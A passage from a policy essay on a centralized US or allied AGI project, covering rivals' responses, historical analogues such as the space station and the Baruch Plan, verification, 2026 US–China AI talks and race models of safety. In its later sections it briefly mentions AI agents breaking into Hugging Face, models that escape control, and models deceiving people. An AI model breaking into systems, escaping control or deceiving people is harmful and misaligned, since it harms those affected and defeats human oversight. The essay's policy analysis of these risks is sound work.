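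Beijing has some reason to think the allies would object to using AGI against China. Many of them trade heavily with China and would suffer in a war with it. Forethought adds that leaders who fear domination by their own partners would demand checks, and that a coalition is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy. But Washington could win most votes alone, and several founding members rely on American troops for their defence.

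A consortium might be less likely to be attacked than a purely American project, even if it frightened China more. With half the data centres outside the United States, no single strike could destroy most of them, and hitting one in Japan or Germany could start a war with several countries. Theft may be more likely, however. Belfield expects an allied project to be less secure than a national one, although more secure than a company. Splitting the weights among nine governments would protect the stored copy, but the project would have to unlock them to run the model, and more people from more countries would then be working near it. Compared with an American project, a consortium would give China more reason to steal and to build a counterproject, and less reason to use force.

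### Guarantees for countries that stay out

Countries outside a project can benefit from it without having a vote. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first AGI project turns into something like a world government, and concludes that countries outside it should receive major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty.

Under the draft treaty, countries in good standing would get a share of the profits, paid access to some of the models, and the right to trade in products developed with AI. The members would also promise them a fair share of newly valuable resources and pledge not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty or persecute people within its borders. To qualify, a country would have to show that it had not tried to train a model above a set computing threshold without the project's permission. It would also have to refrain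 from cyberattacks and other aggression against members. The members would cut countries that did not qualify out of AI-related trade.

These terms could work well for a country with no frontier laboratory, which would gain something while giving up almost nothing. China would have to stop its most advanced AI work in return for a small share. The plan divides half of the 10 percent equally among countries and half by population. If about 190 countries qualified, China would receive roughly 0.03 percent from the equal half and 0.85 percent from the other, a total of just under 0.9 percent. It would have no say in decisions unless it became a member. The Soviet Union turned down a 0.5 percent vote in a far less important project.

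The members would also decide who was in good standing. Most large intelligence services hack foreign governments, so the members could nearly always find a reason to exclude China if they wanted one. The pledge on sovereignty is also open to dispute, because Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory. If the consortium used AI to help defend Taiwan, China would say that this broke the pledge, and the members would deny it.

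The threat to cut off trade may do more harm than the benefits do good. A country that depends on the project's models has something to lose by attacking, but cutting off its access removes that deterrent. The American oil embargo had this effect on Japan in 1941. A consortium that wanted to keep outsiders calm would do better to withdraw benefits gradually and offer a clear way to regain them.

### What would make a pledge believable?

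Pledges like these face the commitment problem. Patell and Guest consider several ways the United States might solve it, but most of them fail.

A government can stake its reputation on a public promise. In one model, this restrains an aggressive government only if it would lose at least as much by breaking the promise as it would gain from domination. If a president values domination at 100 and the trust lost by breaking a promise at 5, the promise would not restrain that president. American voters might not punish a leader for deceiving an adversary, and other countries, once dominated, might no longer be able to.

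Paying a large sum in advance does not prove a government's good faith to its rivals, because an aggressive government would also pay to keep them from acting until it is strong enough. Rivals cannot assume that a government's current intentions will last either, because officials change and power may change the ones who stay.

A deposit that the government would forfeit works better in principle. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If Washington broke its pledge, the host could seize or destroy the chips. A US government with AGI might try to take them back by force, but it would have to attack the host at the same time as the country it meant to attack. Patell and Guest consider the idea speculative and far outside current politics.

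Forethought's proposed foreign data centres and kill switches come close to such a deposit, although they are meant to protect the allies from Washington. To be reassured, Beijing would have to believe that Tokyo or Berlin would switch off a data centre because the Americans were coercing China. Chips in India, Brazil or Switzerland would be more convincing, but they would be easier to steal, and Congress would probably object even more strongly.

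Smaller steps are more realistic. Patell and Guest propose writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI should behave. A purely American project could quietly delete such a rule. In Forethought's consortium, the basic content of the specification would be a major decision, so the United States would need its partners' consent to change it. This is one of the clearest ways shared ownership could strengthen a promise to outsiders.

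Outsiders would still need to check that the models followed the rule and that nobody was secretly training a model without it. Both checks are difficult, especially if the project keeps its methods secret. A model that refused to plan an attack might still help invent a better missile, which the American armed forces could then build without asking the consortium.

Patell and Guest think it would be hard to make a believable pledge to a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and abuse it, though a lot of policy work and some technical breakthroughs might make it possible. They also think such certainty is unlikely. If Chinese leaders merely feared the possibility, several imperfect assurances might keep them from attacking, and the assurances would need to last only until China caught up or the danger passed.

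### What excluded allies could do

A purely American project would also leave out allies that control things the United States needs. A Forethought paper lists ways they could press for a share. Chip-making countries could withhold equipment or threaten to sell it to China. Governments could bar their citizens from working on American AI projects, close their markets to American AI products, or start a joint project of their own, which the author compares to the European aircraft maker Airbus. The list also includes cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war. The author says many of these threats are far from anything governments would do today, and expects them to become plausible only if leaders thought AGI was close.

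The allies' strongest threat, a Dutch halt to exports of chipmaking machines, is also the one most likely to come too late. American companies would still have their existing chips, and factories could keep using the machines they had already bought. The halt would begin to hurt after a year or two, and by then the project might have succeeded. Allies would therefore have to bargain early, before the Americans had all the chips they needed. Japan and South Korea would find it even harder to threaten to supply China, because they depend on American protection.

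US allies would do better negotiating as a group. European governments did so over Intelsat, and Forethought recommends that a small group of democracies form a coalition before approaching Washington. The coalition would have to choose its members, and Forethought's list leaves out France, which has nuclear weapons and a well-known AI company. If French leaders had to buy a minor share in a project that Germany had helped found, they might prefer to start another.

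France and its neighbours have belonged to an American-led consortium before, and they built an alternative when Washington used its control against them. In the late 1960s American officials noted that no country could set up a regional satellite system without rockets, and that this gave Washington a way to protect Intelsat, the consortium it led. When France and West Germany built a satellite called Symphonie, the United States agreed to launch it only if they did not use it commercially. The dispute strengthened the case for a European rocket, and the first Ariane flew in December 1979. Chips are harder to replace than rockets were, but the main supplier of chipmaking machines is in Europe.

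Countries without such an asset could still play the two sides against each other. India would not be a founder in Forethought's plan, and as a non-member it would receive about the same small share as China. It has nuclear weapons, a large pool of engineers and no need to choose a single supplier. When an American-built communications satellite failed in the early 1980s, the Soviet Union let India broadcast television through an Intersputnik satellite free of charge for nearly a year. If the consortium's terms were too harsh, India could likewise use the models that Chinese companies already give away.

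## Does letting rivals into the project reduce their hostile responses?

Forethought's consortium would start without China. Other proposals would include China from the start, on the theory that a government does not sabotage or race against a project it partly owns. The theory is plausible, but the historical evidence for it is only modest. States that joined a rival's project have usually kept one of their own, and the one serious offer to share control of a decisive weapon failed in negotiations.

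### What membership would change

In the inequality used earlier, an attack is worthwhile for an outsider if s × p × D > C. If s is 0.3, p is 0.5, D is 100 and C is 10, the left side is 15, so an attack is worthwhile.

Suppose this state joins the project. A guaranteed share of the medicines, software and profits would reduce its losses if the project succeeded, so D might fall to 60. It would have a vote on how the members used the system, and its engineers could watch the training, which might lower p to 0.3. An attack would destroy its own chips and perhaps kill its own staff at the site, so C might rise to 15. The left side is then 5.4, far below C. Members would know better than outsiders where to strike, but even if that doubled s, the left side would be 10.8, still below C.

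These figures are invented, and they leave out the counterproject. A member might also have less reason to race. If China sent the project a third of its AI chips and many of its best researchers, it would have fewer left for a rival effort, and it could expect a share of the result.

The same arrangements could backfire. Engineers who can watch the training can also copy the weights or carry the methods home. A vote can become a veto, which lets any major member block a dangerous training run if all of them must agree to start it, but lets any member keep the run going if all members must agree to pause it. A member whose chips or electricity the project cannot replace can demand better terms halfway through, which economists call a hold-up. A government can also send a good team to the joint site while a better one works in secret at home, using whatever the first team reports.

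Members can also leave. Suppose membership is worth 5 a year, and a state could gain 30 by leaving with everything it had learned and starting its own project. Staying is worth 50 if ten years of benefits remain but only 25 if five remain, at which point the state does better to leave. A consortium that planned to dissolve once it had built AGI would therefore give its members an incentive to leave shortly before the end, when they knew the most.

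### Russia joined the space station and China did not

The International Space Station is the closest thing to a test, because the United States admitted one rival, Russia, and kept out another, China. President Reagan ordered an American station in 1984, with Europe, Japan and Canada as partners. By 1993 it was badly over budget, and that June the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling it. In September Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, agreed to combine the American and Russian plans, and in December the partners formally invited Russia to join.

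Russia had long experience of running space stations and almost no money. Washington feared that unpaid Russian rocket engineers would work for Iran or another hostile government, and it was also trying to stop a Russian sale of rocket-engine technology to India. Russia dropped the transfer and agreed to follow the international guidelines on missile exports, and NASA paid it $400 million for flights to its Mir station and related work. The United States therefore secured these specific commitments with money as well as a place in the space station project.

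The restraint was incomplete. American officials believed that Russian organisations went on helping Iran's missile programme, and in 2000 Congress restricted station payments to Russia until the president could certify that Moscow was preventing such help. In 2005 Congress made an exception because NASA planned to retire the space shuttle and would need seats on Russian capsules. Between 2011 and 2020 American astronauts had no other way of reaching the station, and the price rose to about $90 million a seat. Russia had already delayed construction in the 1990s by failing to pay the builders of its main module, which arrived about two years late. NASA paid for a substitute in case it never came.

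The International Space Station partnership did not prevent Russia from seizing Crimea in 2014 or launching its full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, though it survived both. In November 2021 Russia blew up one of its own satellites in a missile test, and the debris forced the station's crew, including two Russians, to shelter in their capsules. China, which was not a partner, had carried out a similar test in 2007.

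Membership did protect the International Space Station itself, because Russian engines keep it in orbit and American solar panels supply most of its power, so neither country could easily run it alone. An AGI project has no natural equivalent, since a member that copied the weights would have the whole system. Dividing the encrypted weights among the members, as Forethought suggests, would make them depend on each other in a similar way, but only until somebody obtained a complete copy.

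China's exclusion became law in April 2011. Representative Frank Wolf, who cited espionage and human rights, added a clause to a spending bill that stopped NASA from working with China unless Congress gave specific permission. Congress has renewed the ban ever since. China launched its first small space laboratory, Tiangong-1, in September 2011 and completed the larger Tiangong station in late 2022.

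The ban can't explain why China began its station programme, because Chinese leaders had already approved a plan for crewed flight, a laboratory and then a station in September 1992, a year before Russia joined the Americans. China did want to join the international project, and in 2007 a vice-minister said publicly that it hoped to become the seventeenth partner. It would probably have built its own station even if the partners had admitted it, though perhaps a smaller or later one. The ban may have made the Chinese programme more independent, since its engineers had no foreign partner to rely on.

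### China's place in Galileo

Europe tried partial inclusion when it let China join Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, in October 2003. China promised about €200 million. The Europeans wanted money, access to the Chinese market and an alternative to GPS, which the Pentagon controlled. China also wanted to stop depending on GPS and hoped to learn from European engineers.

The arrangement soon went wrong. Washington worried that a hostile army could use Galileo's precise signal, and pressed the Europeans to limit China's role. The Europeans kept China out of Galileo's encrypted service for governments and gave it no real say in managing the system. When private finance for Galileo collapsed in 2007, the European Union paid for the system itself, which made Chinese money less important. New security rules also favoured European contractors.

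China built its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou, instead of relying on Galileo. It announced in late 2006 that BeiDou would offer an open civilian service, and completed global coverage in 2020. It also claimed frequencies that overlapped with Galileo's encrypted signal, which led to years of negotiation.

China seems to have pursued both Galileo and its own system, BeiDou, from the start, much as a state might join an AGI consortium while keeping a team at home. It started BeiDou in 1994, launched the first test satellites in 2000, and by its own account began the second generation in 2004, within a year or so of joining Galileo and before the Europeans had clearly sidelined it. These dates are evidence against the view that Europe turned China into a competitor by treating it as a junior partner. Membership may even have helped BeiDou, since Chinese engineers reportedly bought atomic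 clocks for their own satellites from a Swiss company that also supplied Galileo.

The Europeans' treatment of China probably influenced how large a system BeiDou became more than whether China built it at all. A China with access to Galileo's best service might have settled for a regional system. But any army would want a navigation signal that no foreign government could switch off, and the Europeans never offered one.

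### The offer to share the atom

The Baruch Plan is the only one of these cases that involved a weapon as decisive as people expect AGI to be. It began with a March 1946 report by a group under two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. The group proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and dangerous nuclear plants. The authority would spread the plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would know at once and have perhaps a year to respond before it could make a bomb.

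President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the idea, and Baruch changed it. Under the version he presented to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, no state could veto its own punishment for cheating, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. A treaty would ban the bomb, states would destroy existing stocks within three months, and inspection would come later.

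Each side asked the other to go first. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own work while the United States still had the only bombs in the world. Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its bombs without knowing what the Soviets were building. Neither government could have relied on the other's promise to take the second step. On 30 December, ten of the twelve members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then failed in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

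Historians who blame Baruch point to his attack on the veto and to the two American atomic tests in the Pacific during the talks. Others doubt that Stalin would have accepted any plan with inspectors, because he had ordered a crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke. The first Soviet reactor began working on 25 December 1946, five days before the vote. That timing makes the self-serving terms on either side look more like a symptom than a cause. But nobody offered Stalin fairer terms, so nobody can show that he would have refused them.

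A joint AGI project would face the problem of order again, with less warning time. A government that seized a uranium plant in 1946 would still have needed months to make a weapon, but one that seized a data centre containing the finished weights would have the system that day.

### How little the cases can show

Governments admit rivals when the risk looks small. The space station had little direct military value, and Europe kept the military part of Galileo to itself. The successes therefore involved less important technologies, while the most relevant case never reached membership. We also don't know how Russia would have acted if it had been left out of the station in 1993. Its restraint over India may owe more to its poverty and its hopes of joining the West than to the station.

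Fusion research is a slightly more encouraging case. In 2006 the United States, China, Russia, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea agreed to build an experimental reactor called ITER in France, and they still work on it together. Each member has a right to the project's results. But China has continued to build fusion machines at home, and a commercial reactor still seems far enough away that no member has had to choose between sharing its work and trying to build one first.

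In all these cases the invited state kept a programme of its own or already had one. In none of them did a great power give up a capability it thought essential in return for a share in somebody else's. They do suggest that a partner will protect a shared machine as long as it needs the machine. A consortium might therefore make an attack on the project less likely while doing much less to prevent espionage or a counterproject.

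### Proposals that include China

The most centralized proposal is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis set out in 2023. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other advanced AI development on their territory, still allow narrower AI, and share the benefits among themselves. The scheme would make little sense without China, because a ban that left out the second-strongest AI country would let that country take the lead.

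Others have called for a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. They often mean different things by it, from a shared computing centre to a single world project. Katzke and Futerman propose a treaty instead of a joint project. Under it, the United States and China would each refrain from building superintelligence and check that the other did the same.

| Proposal | Who would hold the weights? | Who could stop a training run? | How would others detect cheating? |
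|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The consortium, at a secure site | Its governing body, and each member government for runs outside the project | By watching for large training runs elsewhere, though the proposal leaves the rules open |
| CERN-style laboratory | Everyone, if it published its results as CERN does, and otherwise the laboratory | A council of member states | No provision, since CERN does not forbid its members to build rival machines |
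| Verified mutual restraint | Nobody, because neither side would train the model | Each government, on its own territory | Satellites, whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips |

The government hosting MAGIC's site could take it over, a weakness MAGIC shares with the international atomic authority proposed in 1946. A site in a small neutral country would be easier for other states to trust but harder to defend, and the project would still depend on chips from American, Dutch and Taiwanese suppliers. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately set aside whether governments would accept a ban on advanced AI development outside MAGIC, and they did not try to write the rules for enforcing it.

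CERN is a poor model for a secret project, because its founding treaty excludes military work and requires it to publish its results. If an AGI laboratory published its results, China would have no reason to steal them, but terrorist groups could use them too. A laboratory that kept its weights secret would lose the openness that makes CERN easy to join and leave. When CERN ended its cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine, the physicists who lost their places took home knowledge that anyone could read in journals. An expelled member of a secret AGI laboratory could take home knowledge that had never been published.

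Mutual restraint avoids these difficulties, since there would be no weights to steal and no host to seize them. But it also gives up the benefits that make a consortium attractive, and it works only if both governments believe that racing would be worse than waiting. Katzke and Futerman argue that it would be, using the trust dilemma described earlier, in which a state is willing to hold back only if it expects its rival to. They think promises would not be enough, because no realistic penalty for breaking one could outweigh a threat to a state's survival. They rely instead on verification, which lets each state see what the other is doing without changing either's incentives.

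### Inspectors see too much or too little

Arms races are expensive, yet states seldom agree to stop them. Coe and Vaynman offered an explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), which Katzke and Futerman summarise. A treaty needs enough inspection to show that nobody is cheating, but the same inspection may reveal information that would help an enemy in a war. An inspector who comes to confirm that a base has no forbidden missiles also learns which missiles it does have. If no level of access is both sufficient for one side and safe for the other, the two keep arming.

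In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe added that the size of this conflict depends on two features of the technology. The first is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. If they can't, inspectors have to look closely at everything. The second is how far the technology has spread through a country's army and economy. If it is widespread, close inspection exposes a great deal. Arms control is most likely to succeed when military uses are easy to recognise and the technology is kept apart from the rest of society, and least likely when neither is true.

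Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general is close to the worst case for verification, because companies and armies can use the same model to write advertisements or plan an air raid. But they think a project to build superintelligence would be close to the best case. It would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see, and an unfinished system would not yet be part of anyone's economy. A rival would learn nothing new by counting the data centres from orbit, so verification would not conflict with security at that stage. Each state could also keep its big training clusters away from the machines that run its military AI, so that inspectors could visit the clusters without seeing the military systems.

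This argument suits a secluded government project better than the AI industry of 2026. American companies now train their most capable models in data centres that also serve paying customers, and then sell the models, so an inspector would struggle to tell which training runs were steps towards superintelligence. If Washington moved the work to one guarded site, the site would be easier to identify and count, which would make a treaty easier to verify. However, people who want a national AGI project seldom want it to be inspected.

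Katzke and Futerman caution in a footnote that a forbidden project will be much harder to notice if researchers learn to spread training across many sites or need far fewer chips. If inspectors had a 20 percent chance each month of discovering a secret training run, they would have about a 74 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁶) of catching a run that took six months. If better methods cut the run to two months, their chance would fall to 36 percent.

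How reliable verification must be depends on how much a state would gain by cheating undetected. In Katzke and Futerman's game, a state that races alone gets only 2, against 10 for mutual restraint, so nobody gains by cheating, even if inspectors never catch anyone. Suppose instead that a lone winner gets 30 and that a cheat who is caught ends up in a mutual race, which is worth 1. With a 74 percent chance of discovery, cheating is worth about 0.26 × 30 + 0.74 × 1, or 8.5, so a sensible government still keeps the treaty. With a 36 percent chance, cheating is worth nearly 20, about twice as much as restraint. Katzke and Futerman are right that verification can be imperfect, but governments will estimate the payoff from cheating differently, so they may disagree about how reliable verification must be.

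A joint project would still need inspection. Chinese engineers at a shared site could see what the Americans were doing there, which would require the Americans to give up a lot of secrecy. But neither country could tell from the shared site whether the other was running a second project elsewhere, such as an American one in Nevada or a Chinese one in Guizhou. A joint project such as MAGIC would need nearly everything that a treaty of mutual restraint needs, as well as protection for its own weights.

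### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

No government has offered China a place in an AGI project. The official contacts of 2026 were about warnings and safety tests, which give a much more limited view inside a project than membership would.

Trump and Xi met three times, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The May summit laid the ground for new bodies on trade and investment. American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held their first AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry briefing reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, chaired the dialogue.

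At the Washington summit soon afterwards, the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the talks. The White House said that what it called the Super Intelligence Dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) pointed out that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to reveal.

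Those gaps are hard to fill. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other. He suggests they might notify each other when, for example, an AI agent breaks into computers in either country. Hundreds of agents built on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, that July. Kyle Chan, who told Congress that AGI was not Beijing's goal, expects the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

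Chinese commentators wanted more detail. In late September 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary citing people close to the Chinese negotiators, who said that time had been short and that they would take up specific questions in November. The commentary listed a common definition of a major risk, deadlines for reporting a model that had escaped control, and consequences for a side that failed to report. The account also wanted more countries to take part. The foreign ministry took a similar line, saying that China would keep talking to the Americans but regarded the United Nations as the main channel (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

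On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would ease the fear of an uncontrolled AI, which both governments say they share, but not the fear of domination.

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quoted Xi's call for the two countries to make sure AI always stays under human control. Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the two leaders had agreed that a human must be involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

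This understanding is weak evidence of inclusion. It appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, or which operations count as major. Vaynman and Volpe's problem is also severe here, because to confirm that a person approves every Chinese strike, American inspectors would have to see how the Chinese army makes its decisions, and no army would allow that.

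By early December there was no clear public record that the separate AI dialogue, due in November, had taken place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, and on 24 November Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in Caixin, still described it as due that month. He wanted the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The leaders had talked about AI in Shenzhen, so Washington could say that an exchange had happened by November, but that was not the detailed session that the Chinese commentary had described. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

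Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested at a panel covered by VOA that the September results might be close to the most the present relationship allows. He said China is behind but close enough to think it can catch up. That gives China little reason to accept limits and Washington little reason to share.

The United States continued to exclude China during the talks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in other countries. In December a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of building a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Alibaba's chief executive said the company was training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek was reportedly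 using Huawei chips.

Chips are the most obvious thing the United States could offer China in return for inspections or a halt to a counterproject. Bessent says Chinese companies are already ordering few of the Nvidia chips they may legally buy. He thinks they are many years behind in making their own. If so, the offer still has some value. But it will lose value as Chinese factories improve, so an American government that wanted to trade chips for restraint would do better to try before starting a national AGI project than after.

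## What does each response do to the safety that centralization was meant to buy?

The safety argument for a single AGI project depends on its managers having time for testing, so anything that shortens the project's lead leaves less time to test.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to slow down, but, as Bauschard (2026) summarises it in *The Race to What?*, AI development in democracies can slow by no more than American companies' lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If the Americans slowed by more, the Chinese could pull ahead. Amodei was writing about companies, but a national project would face the same limit, and could delay out of caution by only about as many months as it was ahead.

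A project's lead limits how much time it can spend on safety, and its managers might spend much less. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). A president who thinks that way might use a 12-month lead to get 18 months ahead. The limit also assumes that the rival keeps up its pace. If Chinese laboratories slowed down whenever American ones did, the Americans could spend longer on safety than their lead, but Beijing has shown no wish for a matching slowdown.

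### A 12-month lead

Suppose, for illustration, that an American project will finish an AGI system in month 0 and the best Chinese laboratory will finish one in month 12. The Americans can then test their system for up to a year before anyone else has one. The table shows how different responses would change the two dates.

| Response | American system ready | Chinese system ready | American lead |
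|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 0 | Month 12 | 12 months |
| China starts a counterproject | Month 0 | Month 5 | 5 months |
| China steals the weights | Month 0 | Soon after month 0 | Almost none |
| China sabotages the American project | Month 4 | Month 12 | 8 months |
| Each side sabotages the other | Month 6 | Month 18 | 12 months |

A counterproject does not need to be very fast to do this much damage. If China started it two years before month 0, with 36 months of work ahead at its old pace, it would have to work only about a quarter faster to finish in 29 months, in month 5. If China also kept the counterproject secret, the Americans might plan a year of tests and discover in month 5 that they had run out of time.

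Theft removes nearly the whole lead at once, although the Americans would still have more chips to run the system on. The remaining lead depends on when the thieves get in. If they took a three-month-old version and could not improve it, they would be about three months behind.

Sabotaging the American project removes four months of testing and gives nobody extra time, because the Chinese system still arrives in month 12. China could cause a similar delay without hacking. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, points out that China can restrict exports of rare earths and that American data centres rely on many Chinese components. An embargo would not damage safety equipment and would probably carry less risk of war than a cyberattack, though Washington would immediately know who was responsible.

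A government could also combine these responses. If China both started the counterproject and sabotaged the American project, the American system would be ready in month 4 and the Chinese one in month 5, leaving the Americans one month for tests.

When each side delays the other by six months, the lead stays at 12 months and both systems arrive later. Safety researchers at universities and other laboratories gain six more months, but they would have to spend them studying weaker models because nobody would have AGI yet.

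### What a month is worth

Amodei thinks work on weaker models can be very useful, but only if the models are capable enough. He says a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, and studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models a rich source of insight into what can go wrong. He thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment, the work of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

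Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks this is far too little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably need an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. Only if that failed would he have American developers resume, as slowly as they could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

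In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei responds to this kind of proposal by arguing that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, but doubts that Anthropic's standards are anywhere near adequate.

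How much an excluded power's response harms safety depends on how long alignment takes. If a year of tests would make AGI reasonably safe, a counterproject that cuts the lead from 12 months to 5 does great harm. If safety would take ten years, both leads are far too short, and the worst thing a hostile response could do is ruin the chance of an agreement. Nobody knows how long alignment will take, but the longer timeline would weaken the case for centralizing.

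Amodei also wants to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop smuggling and protect model weights, which he believes could widen the American lead over the next three to five years. Bauschard objects that China might see an overwhelming lead as a sign that its chance to act was running out. A 2025 FP Analytics report he cites warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI. A 12-month lead could therefore alarm Chinese military leaders even as it reassured American safety testers.

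### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

A rival's hostility can reduce safety even if the lead stays the same. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed this with a simple model of several teams racing to build the first AI.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

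A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When the parameter µ is large, skill decides the race, and when it is small, a team can easily win by taking risks.

If every team knows how capable the others are, the most capable team wins. Its safety level depends on Δ, the gap in capability between it and the runner-up:

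s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose the gap is 0.4 and the enmity is 0.8, so the formula gives s = 0.5. If the leader chose 0.7 instead, the runner-up could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. Winning would be worth about 0.3 to the runner-up and losing only 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, so it would cut its safety. If the leader chooses 0.5, the runner-up has to cut its safety to 0.1 to win. Winning and losing (0.5 × 0.2) are then both worth 0.1, so it has no reason to overtake.

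This is close to Amodei's limit on caution, but adds enmity. At an enmity of 1, safety equals the gap. At 0.5, the leader can be twice as safe with the same gap, because the runner-up minds losing less. If an excluded power became more hostile, the leader would therefore be less careful, even if the gap did not shrink.

The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to a race among four American companies and one Chinese company, in which the American companies merge. µ is set at 1, and every team knows the others' capabilities.

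| Teams | Enmity | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Five, before the merger | 0.5 | 67% |
| Two, after a merger that changes nobody's attitude | 0.5 | 42% |
| Two, after a merger that doubles enmity | 1 | 67% |

Merging helps a lot if attitudes stay the same, because two randomly drawn teams tend to be further apart than the best two of five. If the merger doubles enmity, the whole gain disappears. Even without that increase, the estimated gain is probably too large, since the model assumes the same enmity between every pair of teams. American companies probably mind losing to each other less than losing to China, so merging them would remove only the milder rivalries.

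More surprisingly, information about capabilities can make disaster more likely. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 2, the probability of disaster is zero if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. It rises to 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and to 42 percent if each knows both. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is weak only if every team is. When they know everyone's, even a strong leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind.

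A secret national project would resemble the middle case, since it would know its own progress but have to guess its rival's. The model therefore gives some support to secrecy between bitter enemies. When enmity is lower and risk-taking counts for more, openness can be safer. For example, with enmity and µ both at 0.5, two teams have a 67 percent chance of disaster if they know each other's capabilities and 78 percent if they don't.

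Sarah Kreps concluded instead that uncertainty about a rival's progress is the greatest danger, but she was writing about war, whereas the teams in this model cannot attack, spy or negotiate. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can interfere with the trust an agreement needs.

The advice to reduce the number of teams does not always hold. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters far more than risk-taking, extra teams make the race safer because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners. At an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 5, where µ is the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, the risk of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and about 1 percent with five. At µ = 1, it is 56 percent with two teams and 72 percent with five.

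These results are theoretical. Nobody has measured enmity or µ for real laboratories, and a real team can improve its capability by spending more, as a counterproject would. The model is useful mainly because it separates two effects that supporters of centralization tend to treat as one. Centralization reduces the number of competitors, but it may also make the remaining ones more hostile.

### Would one Western project race less?

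Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), which they call a rough research note, suggests that a single project would reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside it might still compete, and regulators could curb racing among separate companies without merging them. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because companies examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible and build safer products where customers can tell the difference.

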